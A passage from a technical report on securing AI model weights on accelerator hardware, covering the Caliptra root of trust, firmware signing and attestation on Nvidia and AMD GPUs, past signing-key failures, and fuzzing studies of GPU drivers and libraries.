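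The reviewers retested the code in October 2023, four months before the release of version 1.0. They marked 25 findings as fixed. The project accepted the risk of the remaining finding, an informational one about identifiers that stay the same after an error.

Kisliakov and colleagues praised the use of Rust and found only one memory-corruption bug, which had low impact. But the firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, where the compiler relaxes its memory checks, and the reviewers did not have time to read them all. They also found the protection against fault injection incomplete and recommended adding hardware defences.

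Their most far-reaching criticism was of the design. In the only boot mode then available, another part of the chip loaded Caliptra's firmware, and Caliptra could not verify the loader's firmware. The loader was therefore the actual root of measurement, and a buyer had to trust both it and Caliptra. Subsystem mode reduces this problem because Caliptra authenticates the MCU's changeable firmware before it runs, but the buyer must still trust the MCU's ROM.

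Later work shows that the review did not find all the bugs. MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security-relevant bugs that the project had fixed in the core firmware after March 2026. Fifteen involved problems that Rust's memory safety does not prevent, such as missing authorisation, faulty signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it. Another bug allowed arbitrary direct memory access because the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address supplied.

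The study's own scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware produced 37 findings that maintainers confirmed as previously unknown bugs. There were fewer than 37 separate flaws, because the scans ran several times and could report the same flaw more than once. The study also defined bugs broadly, including missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with another capability, such as physical access. When more than one maintainer judged a finding, they agreed only 51 percent of the time.

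Caspia Technologies claims to have found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority problems in the hardware design. It has given details of only one category, resistance to fault injection, and no independent party appears to have checked the results. If any of these problems are real, they matter more than the firmware bugs, because a software update cannot change a deployed chip's circuits.

Outsiders could find these bugs because they could read Caliptra's code, which they cannot do with the firmware of Nvidia's FSP. The bug counts therefore do not show that Caliptra is worse than closed designs.

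### Which chips contain it

Public confirmation that any shipping accelerator contains Caliptra is hard to find. Shortly after Caliptra was announced in 2022, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft planned to put it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD to follow soon after. In 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" without naming a product. MacDonald and colleagues describe Caliptra as shipping in production but do not name an accelerator.

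The Caliptra products that suppliers name are not accelerators. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells circuits for generating and storing device secrets, lists Caliptra products from ASPEED, a maker of server management chips, along with unnamed memory and networking chips. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control unit.

The H100 reached customers before Caliptra 1.0 existed and boots from Nvidia's own FSP. AMD's MI455X, part of the MI400 series that AMD (2026) launched in July, has a "silicon root of trust", but that phrase could describe many designs. Microsoft has launched an inference accelerator, described in its *Maia 200*, but there is no public confirmation that it uses Caliptra. Google's TPU servers rely on a separate Google chip, Titan. Given the plans of Caliptra's founders, some recent accelerators plausibly contain it, but a model owner should ask the vendor which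 version, if any, a particular chip has.

OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, has a clearer record of deployment. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks were shipping with OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton.

### Whether Caliptra makes an accelerator trustworthy

Suppose an accelerator contains a flawless implementation of Caliptra and loads a closed-source resource manager with an undiscovered bug. Caliptra reports the correct hash, which matches the vendor's reference value, so the key management system releases the key to the weights. An attacker who then exploits the bug can read device memory. Attestation still passes, because Caliptra measured the code before the attack and the attack changed only the running program.

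Once someone has found a firmware bug, measurement lets the model owner refuse keys to any accelerator that still reports the hash of the vulnerable version, even if the cloud operator claims to have updated it. Measurement also reveals a modified image, provided that the code that takes the measurement is trustworthy.

Chip designers can also make mistakes when integrating the open block into a chip. CHIPS Alliance wants them to adopt its code unmodified, but its specification doesn't cover integration. The surrounding chip supplies the signals that indicate whether debugging is on and which component sent a command. If a designer connected the debug signal wrongly, Caliptra could certify a chip as locked while its debug port was open. The project's threat model also lists false measurements from the surrounding chip as a possible attack.

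Some buyers will get Caliptra inside a larger commercial product. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes a Rambus product that leaves the Caliptra core unmodified but handles traffic between the core, the host processor and the rest of the chip. A reviewer who had read all of Caliptra's code would still need to examine the Rambus product.

Caliptra's designers can reasonably reply that they never meant it to establish that all the other firmware is trustworthy. Russinovich and Kelly promised trustworthy attestation, which is a narrower promise than a trustworthy accelerator. Chip makers previously built many different roots of trust, and a 2023 Hot Chips talk listed this fragmentation as a problem. A shared design lets the companies concentrate their reviews and fixes on the same code. Hemaprabhu Jayanna of AMD told SemiAnalysis that Caliptra was not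 a place for vendors to add their own features, and Kelly wanted it to stay "very clean and lean".

This reply justifies using Caliptra as a foundation, but because competing vendors share the design, a single bug in the ROM could permanently affect chips from several of them. The project has also grown since Kelly's remark. Its runtime firmware now handles over 100 commands, and version 2.1 manages encryption keys for storage drives.

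Engineers from Marvell and Altera have proposed making Caliptra the only source of data encryption keys for all of a chip's hardware blocks. According to CHIPS Alliance, these would include the blocks that encrypt memory and PCIe traffic. An attacker who broke into Caliptra on such a chip might obtain the keys protecting the weights in transit, as well as the ability to forge attestations.

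## Signing keys and the power to issue updates

An accelerator accepts new firmware if its signature can be verified with a public key that the chip trusts. The matching private key is the signing key, and whoever can use it can replace the code that guards the weights. On an Nvidia H100, for example, a new release of GSP-RM, the GPU's resource manager, could contain a routine that copies device memory to the host. If the release had a valid signature, secure boot would start it, because secure boot checks who signed the code but doesn't check what the code does.

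### Why attestation does not remove the dependency

Attestation lets a model owner compare a firmware image's hash with a reference value, but on Nvidia GPUs this would not catch a malicious release that Nvidia itself had issued. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure on an H100:

1. The verifier, a program in the confidential virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the kernel driver.
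2. It swaps the chain's root certificate for its own local copy, so that a tampered driver can't supply a false one, and checks the signatures.
3. It asks an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It fetches the GPU's attestation report, which has 64 measurement records, and checks the signature.
5. It downloads the reference integrity manifests for the reported driver and VBIOS versions from another Nvidia service, checks their signatures, and compares the hashes.

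Nvidia issues the certificates, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries. If Nvidia signed a malicious release and listed its hash, every check would still pass. An intruder who controlled both firmware signing and the manifests could do the same.

The manifests help more against a thief who has only the firmware signing key. The GPU would run the thief's image, but no manifest would list its hash, so the verifier would reject the GPU. This protects only operators who check attestation before they release the key that decrypts the weights. A model owner can also keep a private list of accepted hashes and refuse new ones for a while, but if the firmware is closed, the owner has little basis for deciding when to accept a release.

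Nvidia's attestation also doesn't cover the kernel driver. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported loading a modified kernel module and still passing verification. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the GPU firmware that the driver delivers, not the driver itself. Because the driver negotiates the keys that protect traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU, the model owner has to verify it separately, through attestation of the server's main processor.

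### From source code to a running chip

A firmware release goes through roughly six steps, and different attackers can enter at different ones:

1. Engineers change the source code and colleagues review it. A rogue employee could add a weakness that looks like an ordinary mistake.
2. A build system compiles the source into an image. An intruder in this system can insert code that appears nowhere in the source, so reviewers never see it.
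3. The vendor signs a hash of the image. A thief with a copy of the signing key can start here, with an image of their own, and an employee with signing rights can do so without stealing anything.
4. The vendor publishes the image and its reference hash. An attacker who controls this step can list a malicious image as genuine.
5. The operator installs the release, either along with the kernel driver or, for the VBIOS, by flashing it separately.
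6. The chip checks the signature at the next boot. On H100 boards with an external root-of-trust chip, the double check of the FSP's firmware guards against a fault in one of the checkers, but it would not stop a thief whose stolen key satisfied both.

A government can use a legal order to intervene at any of the first four steps, directing a vendor to write, sign and deliver particular code. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to create and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government withdrew its request after finding another way to unlock the phone. No similar order against an accelerator vendor is publicly known, but one could be secret and could target a single customer.

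### Rollback protection

An attacker doesn't need a signing key if the chip still accepts an old, genuine release with a known flaw. To prevent this, a vendor can put a security version number in the signed part of each image and raise it when a release fixes a vulnerability. The chip stores the lowest number it will accept and refuses any image with a lower one.

The attacker must not be able to lower this minimum version, so designers often store it in fuses, which a chip can burn but never restore. In a simple scheme, the minimum equals the number of burned fuses. A chip that has burned three of its 32 fuses refuses an image with version 2, accepts one with version 5, and can raise its minimum 29 more times. A cautious operator therefore tests a new release before burning more fuses, and the chip still accepts the old release during the test.

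The Linux kernel documentation lists what the driver sends to the FSP when a Hopper GPU boots, and the list contains no version number. Any minimum-version check must therefore rely on data in the signed image or in the chip. Nvidia does not appear to have published when it raises the minimum version on its data-centre GPUs.

A list of forbidden images is an alternative to a counter. UEFI Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a server's operating system, uses such a list. Matrosov and Pagani (2025) found in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* that the copy of the list on the UEFI Forum's website lacked some of the hashes in Microsoft's copy. Any vendor that used the Forum's copy left its devices open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

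AMD's EPYC server processors use a third method, which ties the attestation key to the firmware version, as Google's Titan chip also does. In simplified form:

attestation key = F(secret seed, firmware version)

Old firmware should receive only the key for its own version and never the seed, so it can't sign a report that claims a newer version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the seed on an EPYC "Milan" processor. The researchers ran their own code on an older firmware release and used that access to work out how AMD protected the seed. With the seed, an attacker can forge reports for any later version, including one that fixes the flaw. The attack affects an inference node's host processor but not the accelerator's own keys.

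### How signing has failed

None of the publicly reported cases below involved a signing key for accelerator firmware. Some affected an accelerator vendor or the servers around accelerators, and the rest are only analogies.

| Date | Case | What failed | Relation to accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Nvidia | Secrecy of two certificates' keys for Windows software | Accelerator vendor, but not its chips |
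| April 2023 | MSI | Secrecy of firmware signing keys | Analogy |
| July 2024 | PKfail | Replacement of test keys before sale | Host firmware, including some servers |
| February 2025 | AMD microcode | Signature check | Host processors of inference nodes |
| October 2026 | eMudhra | Generation of random keys | Analogy |
| October 2026 | Keystone | Secrecy of a device authentication key | Analogy |

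ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022) reported that the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia in 2022 and leaked files including two code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to sign malware. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*. Windows still accepted them for drivers because of a Microsoft exception for certificates issued before 29 July 2015, according to Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022). That exception clearly covered the older certificate.

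ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) advised that administrators could block the certificates with their own policy while they waited for Microsoft to revoke them. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* says one of the certificates has since been revoked, but notes that revocation happens only after someone notices the malware and alerts Microsoft. The direct risk to model weights was small because inference nodes mostly run Linux, but the theft shows that intruders have reached signing material inside the main accelerator vendor. The published accounts don't mention firmware keys, which Nvidia may have kept elsewhere.

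#### Keys that manufacturers could not replace

The theft from MSI, a computer maker, was harder to repair. A ransomware group published 1.5 TB of the company's data, including 27 keys for signing firmware images and four private keys for Intel Boot Guard. Boot Guard checks a machine's earliest firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has burned into the hardware. Matrosov and Pagani linked the four Boot Guard keys to 116 MSI devices. They also found that some firmware released in 2025 still depended on leaked Boot Guard keys, because manufacturers can't easily change the hash.

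Besides the MSI leak, a 2022 leak of firmware code exposed five more Boot Guard keys and affected products from Lenovo, Intel and the server maker Supermicro. In 2025 the laptop maker Clevo included Boot Guard private keys in a public update package. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned that an attacker who could write to an affected machine's flash storage could use those keys to sign and install malicious firmware. An accelerator that trusts a single fixed key would have the same problem if that key leaked. Designers can avoid this by including the hashes of several keys, and fuses that disable the keys one at a time.

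The Platform Key controls the lists of software that UEFI Secure Boot allows and forbids. Binarly's *PKfail untrusted platform keys undermine secure boot on UEFI ecosystem* reported that hundreds of products used a test Platform Key that the firmware supplier AMI had generated. AMI had probably put the key in its reference code and expected manufacturers to replace it. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and the private half of one such key had leaked in 2023.

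*PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports that 791 of the 10,095 firmware images later uploaded to Binarly's free checking service (7.8 percent) had an untrusted Platform Key, including some from enterprise servers. Pagani's figure of 8.5 percent appears to divide the affected images by the unaffected ones. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for all devices, because users chose what to upload.

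PKfail was easier to repair than the Boot Guard leaks because software can replace a Platform Key. Manufacturers issued firmware updates, and Microsoft and its partners released a key-replacement tool, which CERT/CC hosts. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected devices among that year's releases. Some Supermicro servers had management-controller firmware signed with a test key. Supermicro rejected the pair's report of this, arguing that the key had not leaked and was protected much like a production key. Management controllers have also had flaws in how they check firmware images.

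#### A forged signature without a stolen key

In 2025, Google researchers could make AMD processors accept microcode they had written themselves, even though AMD's private key was still secret. Microcode is low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that a processor checks a signature by first reducing the public key and the microcode patch to short values, and that AMD used the CMAC function for this step, which needed a secure hash function.

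CMAC uses a secret key, and anyone who knows that key can construct different inputs with the same result. Every processor needs the key to do the check, so extracting it from one processor compromises all that share it. AMD had also used an example key from a NIST publication in its processors from Zen 1 to at least Zen 4. The researchers could therefore forge both a public key and a patch that passed the check.

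The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a rogue cloud operator has. According to AMD, it could destroy the confidentiality and integrity of a confidential virtual machine. The affected products include the EPYC 9004 series, and the eight-GPU H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested has two processors from that series. So the flaw affects the trusted base of real Nvidia nodes, although it is not in the GPU. AMD said in a June 2025 notice on MiTAC's *Security Center* that it had received no reports of the attack being used.

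Google reported the flaw in September 2024 and published it 131 days later, after AMD had sent a fix to its customers. The fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function, but each server's manufacturer has to supply it in a BIOS update. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a server without the update can't load microcode newer than AMD's release of 27 October 2025, so it also misses later security fixes. AMD advises users of confidential virtual machines to check the attestation report to confirm the repair. On Milan processors, the seed extraction of 2026 makes this check unreliable, because an attacker with the seed can forge a report that appears to come from a repaired machine.

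#### Predictable and stolen keys in 2026

The Indian certificate authority eMudhra generated eight private keys that outsiders could guess, including one that was the number 4. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), two of the eight belonged to code-signing certificates, and the keys had been guessable since April 2025. Chrome blocked the certificates within two hours of the report, but software other than browsers will take much longer to fix.

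Keystone, a maker of hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, leaked the key it uses to verify that a device is genuine. Protos' *Keystone to destroy almost 19,000 wallets after device key leak* reported that the company would switch new devices to another key and destroy its unshipped stock. Similarly, an attacker who stole a key that certifies accelerators' identities could pass off a fake device as a genuine GPU.

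### Countermeasures and their limits

A hardware security module holds a signing key and signs on request without releasing the key. Such modules would have kept the MSI and Clevo keys out of ordinary files. But a module signs whatever an authorised user submits, so an intruder in the build system can still obtain a genuine signature. A module would also have made no difference to the AMD flaw, because the researchers never needed AMD's private key.

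A vendor can require several approvers, for example any three of five officers, so that a rogue employee can't sign an update alone. The approvers usually see a hash and a description of the release, and can't tell from these whether the build system inserted extra code. A legal order to the company can bind all of them.

Reproducible builds help approvers check that a firmware image came from the source code it is supposed to come from. Two teams compile the same source on separate systems, and the approvers sign only if the hashes of the two images match. The source need not be public, since a vendor could show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A match would not reveal a weakness that an employee hid in the source, because both builds would contain it.

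A public log makes it harder to give one customer a special release. The log is an append-only list of the hashes of all signed images, arranged in a tree so that a short proof can show that an entry is present. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n entries, so for a million releases it needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A key management system could require this proof before providing the key to the weights.

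A log can't prevent a malicious release, and it deters one only if somebody examines the entries. If the firmware is closed, outsiders may see an unexpected entry but can't tell what the image does. In the eMudhra case, Chrome's team found no rogue certificates in the public logs, according to The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026). Those logs cover website certificates, so they don't show what someone may have signed with the two code-signing keys.

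Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, uses dual signing, so both the chip's vendor and its owner must sign Caliptra's firmware. A thief with the vendor's key would also need the owner's, and a vendor under a legal order could not update the firmware without the owner's signature. OpenTitan instead divides control through an early boot stage called ROM_EXT, which authenticates the owner's firmware and restricts its access to security-critical parts of the chip before starting it, as MacDonald and colleagues describe.

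The "owner" in dual signing is whoever owns the chip. For rented accelerators this is normally the cloud provider, so the model owner can block an update only if the provider does so on their behalf. A chip owner who can't inspect the source code signs without knowing what the firmware does, but can still delay a release or check that other customers received the same one. A flaw in the ROM that checks the signatures could let an attacker bypass both. A chip maker could also require two signatures for Caliptra's own firmware but only one for a much larger resource manager elsewhere on the chip.

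### Who can sign each layer

Gu and colleagues confirm that Nvidia signs the GSP's firmware. Table entries marked "inferred" are based on who designs the chip or runs the servers, not on a published signing policy.

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU | AWS Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator firmware | Nvidia | AMD (inferred) | Google (inferred) | AWS (inferred) |
| Reference values and revocation | Nvidia | AMD (inferred) | Google (inferred) | AWS (inferred) |
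| Host processor's microcode | Processor's maker | Processor's maker | Processor's maker | Processor's maker |
| Host and BMC firmware | Server maker or its supplier | Server maker or its supplier | Google (inferred) | AWS (inferred) |
| Kernel driver | Whoever builds the operating system image | Same | Same (inferred) | Same (inferred) |

None of the four companies appears to have disclosed how many people must approve a signature on accelerator firmware, or whether every customer receives the same image. For Nvidia and AMD GPUs, the server maker's entry can leave out other parties. In the PKfail case, AMI's test key ended up controlling other companies' products.

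With a rented TPU or Trainium chip, the company that signs the accelerator's firmware also runs the host and its network. A single rogue team or legal order could therefore be enough to get malicious firmware installed and the weights sent out. With an Nvidia GPU in another company's cloud, malicious firmware from Nvidia would have to send the weights through a host and network run by the cloud provider, which could notice or block the transfer, particularly if it limits output as RAND recommends.

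## Drivers and runtime libraries on AMD and Nvidia hardware

An accelerator checks the signature on its firmware but not on the server software that controls it, which is mainly the kernel driver and the runtime library. AMD publishes the source code of both, while Nvidia publishes the source of its kernel driver but keeps most of its libraries closed. Researchers have searched both vendors' open code for bugs, which provides some evidence on whether AMD's openness makes the weights safer.

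### How a matrix reaches device memory

Suppose a model includes a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights at two bytes each, or 128 MiB. The steps for using it are broadly the same on AMD and Nvidia GPUs:

1. The runtime library opens a device file, the operating system's entry point to the kernel driver. The driver gives the process its own set of page tables on the GPU.
2. The library asks for 128 MiB of device memory through an ioctl, a system call that carries a command specific to one driver. The driver picks free memory and records the process as its owner.
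3. The driver maps the memory by writing page-table entries, which translate the addresses that the process uses into locations in device memory. With pages of 2 MiB, the matrix needs 64 entries.
4. The library puts a copy command in a queue, and the GPU copies the weights from the staging buffer in host memory.
5. The library loads a compiled GPU program, gives it the matrix's address and queues it to run. Programmers call such a program a kernel, although it has nothing to do with the operating system's kernel.
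6. When the process frees the matrix or exits, the driver removes the 64 entries, has the memory wiped and marks it as free.

The kernel driver takes little part in steps 4 and 5. *Moneta* (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2025), a study of bugs in GPU drivers, explains that most drivers can map GPU buffers directly into a process, which then sends some kinds of data to the GPU without a system call. This is faster, but the driver can't check everything the process sends. Isolation between processes then depends on the page tables that the driver wrote earlier and on the GPU, which enforces them.

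| Operation | Possible mistake | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate | Driver treats memory as free while a process still uses it | Weights, to the next process that receives the memory |
| Map | Driver writes the wrong location into a page-table entry | Whatever is at that location, in device or host memory |
| Copy | Library copies to the wrong place or leaves the staging buffer full | Weights in host memory |
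| Launch | GPU program reads beyond its own data | Other data of the same process, including weights |
| Release | Driver skips the wipe or leaves an old entry in place | Leftover weights, or the next owner's data |

Freeing memory normally changes only the driver's records, so the weights stay in place until something overwrites them. AMD's driver has a flag that makes it wipe a block of device memory on release, and it sets this flag for memory it allocates to compute programs. On Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode, the SEC2 engine wipes device memory. Wiping device memory doesn't clear the compute cores' small on-chip memories, which hold pieces of the weights during a calculation.

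Jung and colleagues consider a compromised library less dangerous than a compromised kernel driver, because the library controls one process and the driver controls the whole operating system. They rank a compromised GPU between the two, because it breaks the isolation between processes on the GPU but an IOMMU can keep it from attacking the kernel. This order makes sense for a computer that runs many programs. On an inference node, however, the library shares a process with the weights, so compromising the library is enough to expose them.

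Errors in GPU programs matter for the same reason. Fuzzing can find them by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026), who both work at Nvidia, say in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* that developers rarely fuzz GPU software. Tests of individual GPU programs raise false alarms, testers get no feedback on which GPU code has run, and the tools that measure coverage conflict with those that detect errors.

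### AMD's driver, ROCm and firmware

AMD's kernel driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux kernel. Kernel developers outside AMD can comment on changes before they go in, and Linux distributions build the driver together with the rest of the kernel. AMD also offers a separate package with a newer version. A component called amdkfd handles compute work, including the queues and memory of programs that use ROCm, AMD's open-source compute software. (A different AMD driver runs on the host when several virtual machines share a GPU.)

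The lowest layer of ROCm, the ROCr runtime, opens the device file, allocates memory and creates queues. Above it, HIP provides functions modelled closely on CUDA's, which lets a framework such as PyTorch support both vendors with much of the same code. ROCm also includes libraries of ready-made GPU programs: rocBLAS for multiplying matrices, MIOpen for other neural network operations, and RCCL for moving data between GPUs.

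ROCm's compiler is AMD's version of LLVM, an open-source compiler project. It must be trusted even if it never runs on the inference node, because a tampered compiler could insert code into every GPU program it produces. Some serving frameworks also compile GPU programs when they load a model, so the compiler runs on the same node as the plaintext weights.

The firmware underneath is closed. Linux distributions ship most of it as binary images, which amdgpu loads when it starts the GPU. The images run on several small processors:

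- The security processor checks the signatures of the other images and loads them. An attacker who controlled it could run altered firmware on the rest of the chip.
- The power management firmware sets voltages and clock speeds. It has no need to handle weights, but an attacker could use it to try to disturb a security check elsewhere on the chip.
- The scheduling firmware chooses which process's queue runs next on the compute cores. If it paired one process's program with another's page tables, the program could read the other's weights.
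- The firmware of the DMA engines moves data in and out of device memory, so a flaw there could copy weights to the wrong place.

AMD's open driver still does much of the initialisation and memory management that Nvidia has moved into the GSP's firmware. Outsiders can therefore read more of the code that controls an AMD GPU, even though both vendors keep their firmware secret.

### Nvidia's open modules and closed libraries

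Nvidia released its kernel modules as open source in May 2022, under both the GPL and MIT licences. The first release was aimed at data-centre GPUs. The open modules are now installed by default, but Nvidia still requires the closed driver for the pre-Turing Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations. The main module, nvidia.ko, controls the GPU. Another, nvidia-uvm.ko, lets the CPU and GPU use the same addresses for shared data.

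According to TechRadar's *Nvidia launches open source GPU kernel modules for Linux*, the open modules use the same user-mode libraries as the closed driver, and both the libraries and the firmware must come from the same release as the modules. The CUDA software is the largest closed part on the host. Its user-mode driver turns CUDA calls into hardware commands, and cuBLAS and cuDNN supply most of the ready-made GPU programs.

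| Component | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | amdgpu: open, part of Linux | Kernel modules: open, separate from Linux |
| Lowest user-mode layer | ROCr: open | CUDA user-mode driver: closed |
| Programming interface | HIP: open | CUDA runtime: closed |
| Compiler | LLVM-based: open | Mostly closed |
| Matrix and neural network libraries | rocBLAS, MIOpen: open | cuBLAS, cuDNN: closed |
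| Communication between GPUs | RCCL: open | NCCL: open |
| Device firmware | Closed | Closed |

### What fuzzing found in the kernel drivers

GPU drivers are hard to fuzz because most commands work only after many others have run. A command that maps memory, for example, needs a valid identifier for memory that an earlier command allocated, and random inputs rarely contain one.

Jung and colleagues got around this by running a graphics program and a compute program in a virtual machine with a GPU, and saving snapshots of the whole machine while the driver was busy. They then restored the snapshots on a server without a GPU, imitated the GPU's replies in software, and sent the driver altered system calls. They tested each driver this way for 24 hours in 128 parallel copies.

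The snapshots more than doubled the number of basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch) that the fuzzer reached for Nvidia, from 7,591 to 17,115. For AMD, they raised the number by 7 percent, from 3,613 to 3,879.

The campaigns found ten previously unknown bugs: five in Nvidia's driver, three in AMD's and two in the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. Jung and colleagues reproduced each bug on a real GPU, and the vendors confirmed all ten. In two of the Nvidia bugs, the driver reserved too little kernel memory for an object and then wrote past the end of that memory. Nvidia rated both as high severity because an attacker might use them to run code or read information. One of the two appeared only when testing started from a snapshot taken after 9,441 system calls. Each of the AMD bugs could be triggered with two or three system calls and no preparation.

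*StepStone* (Zou, Pu et al., 2026) tested the drivers through the vendors' libraries. It used a language model to turn the documentation of CUDA, Vulkan, OpenCL and OpenGL ES into machine-readable descriptions of each function. A fuzzer then called the functions in generated sequences, and the libraries translated the calls into well-formed driver commands. In one seven-day session for each driver, the fuzzer found 11 new bugs, all in Nvidia's open modules. Seven came from CUDA calls and four from Vulkan calls.

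One of the 11 was in code that maps device memory into a process. The driver used a record it had already freed, which contained the physical address to map. Zou and colleagues concluded from the source code that an attacker who controlled the record's contents could potentially read any page of physical memory, but they did not report doing so. Under passthrough, those pages would belong to the virtual machine, and some could still hold plaintext weights.

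| | Jung and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | System calls | Library calls |
| Duration per driver | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Nvidia GPUs | Three generations | Eight RTX 6000 Ada cards |
| AMD GPU | One Radeon RX 580 | One Radeon RX 7900 XT |
| Nvidia bugs | 5 | 11 |
| AMD bugs | 3 | 0 |

Zou and colleagues warn against ranking the vendors by these counts. Their Nvidia tests ran on a server with four 32-core processors, while their AMD tests ran on a desktop with one 8-core processor. The Nvidia driver also has about five times as much code. If both drivers had the same number of findable bugs per line, 11 bugs in Nvidia's would correspond to about 2 in AMD's. An equally thorough search of AMD's driver would then find none about one time in nine, and the slower machine makes that result even more likely.

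In contrast, the earlier study, *Moneta*, found about three times as many bugs in AMD's driver as in Nvidia's, relative to code size, but with only eight bugs in total, this difference could easily be chance. Neither study used AMD's Instinct accelerators, which serve large models, and the compute program in *Moneta* only drew a fractal. Fuzzers are also better at finding crashes than at finding missing permission checks, which a careful reader of the source might notice.

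### Flaws found by hand in Nvidia's modules

The security firm Quarkslab found two more flaws in Nvidia's open modules by manually probing their memory management. Only Nvidia's own libraries are supposed to send commands to the modules, but the published header files define the command format, so the researchers could write commands themselves. Both flaws let an ordinary process interfere with the operating system kernel. A command involving memory that belonged to no particular GPU crashed part of the driver, which left it holding a pointer to freed kernel memory. Quarkslab used this pointer to read and write kernel memory. On an inference node, an attacker who could do that could also reach the serving process's memory.

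The demonstration ran on a laptop and relied partly on the webcam's driver, so it would not work unchanged on a server. But the flaws were in Nvidia's release 570.86.15, which Gu and colleagues had also run in a confidential virtual machine with an H100.

Nvidia fixed both flaws in October 2025. On 16 October, the vulnerability group of EGI (EGI SVG), a federation of research computing centres, issued an advisory that covers the dangling pointer, *CRITICAL risk NVIDIA use-after-free vulnerabilities* (2025). A public exploit already existed, so the group gave sites until 24 October to patch, apply a mitigation or remove the software. Sites that failed to act risked suspension.

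Quarkslab also examined Nvidia's fix. Nvidia had written a safer version of the function that had left the pointer behind, but seemed to use it in only one place. Code that still called the original function might be vulnerable if a different bug crashed the driver at the wrong moment, though Quarkslab had not tested this. With a closed-source driver, customers would have had to disassemble it to check the fix this way.

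### Nova and other replacements

At least 15 of the 18 Nvidia bugs in these three investigations appear to be memory errors, many of which Rust would prevent in Nova, the new open-source driver. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* argues that GPU drivers benefit especially because they do so many things at once. But the Rust compiler cannot detect when a driver writes the wrong device address into a GPU page table.

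Nova began as a skeleton of 1,207 lines, about 700 of them Rust. Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* described that version as not yet practical for users. Nova's core part starts the GSP and exchanges commands with it, and a second part provides the standard Linux graphics interface. *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) lists two more parts, one for virtual GPUs and one for fwctl, a Linux framework that lets programs send commands to a device's firmware.

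By October 2026 the Nova driver could start the GSP firmware on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell and had some basic functions, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*. Its developers want it to replace Nvidia's open modules eventually. But it did not yet support CUDA, and Nvidia will have to adapt its current libraries because Nova doesn't offer the interface they expect. Nova therefore can't yet run an ordinary CUDA inference server. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá por entregas*, reported in November that part of Nova's support for virtual GPUs would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest would not arrive before 7.6.

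Once Nova is ready, it will reduce privileged code on the host, but partly by leaving work to the closed GSP firmware. Rust for Linux presents this as a maintenance advantage, though it doesn't help an auditor.

The nvdriver project replaces nvidia.ko with new code, mainly in Rust, and keeps Nvidia's libraries and firmware. It already runs CUDA programs. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* calls it a clean-room implementation, while Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* attributes it to AI-assisted reverse engineering. Linuxiac reported in December 2026 that the driver was still experimental. The driver can also let other devices read GPU memory directly, including on consumer cards where Nvidia restricts such access. This can speed up work on several GPUs, but a company protecting weights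 would have to control every device that could read the memory this way.

### Whether open source makes AMD's stack safer

Both vendors' kernel drivers are now open, so the main difference is in the libraries.

Open source code helps researchers find bugs. Jung and colleagues needed the source of all three drivers to compile error detectors into them. Zou and colleagues could do the same with the kernel drivers but not with CUDA, and they note that Nvidia's terms forbid reverse engineering it. As a result, they couldn't tell how many test inputs CUDA had rejected without passing them to the driver. They describe most GPU libraries as closed, but ROCm is open source, so a researcher could build error detectors into its runtime and maths libraries.

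An operator can also compile AMD's driver and libraries from source. An intruder in AMD's build system could then no longer add code to them, but the operator would have to protect its own build system and compiler. With Nvidia hardware, an operator can compile the kernel modules from source but must use Nvidia's prebuilt CUDA libraries.

An operator with capable engineers can also fix a flaw in ROCr the same day it is found, whereas a CUDA customer has to wait for Nvidia. Nvidia's customers can patch the open kernel modules themselves, and could have extended the fix that Quarkslab thought incomplete. But since all parts of Nvidia's stack must match, a customer who can't upgrade everything has to adapt the fix to an older release.

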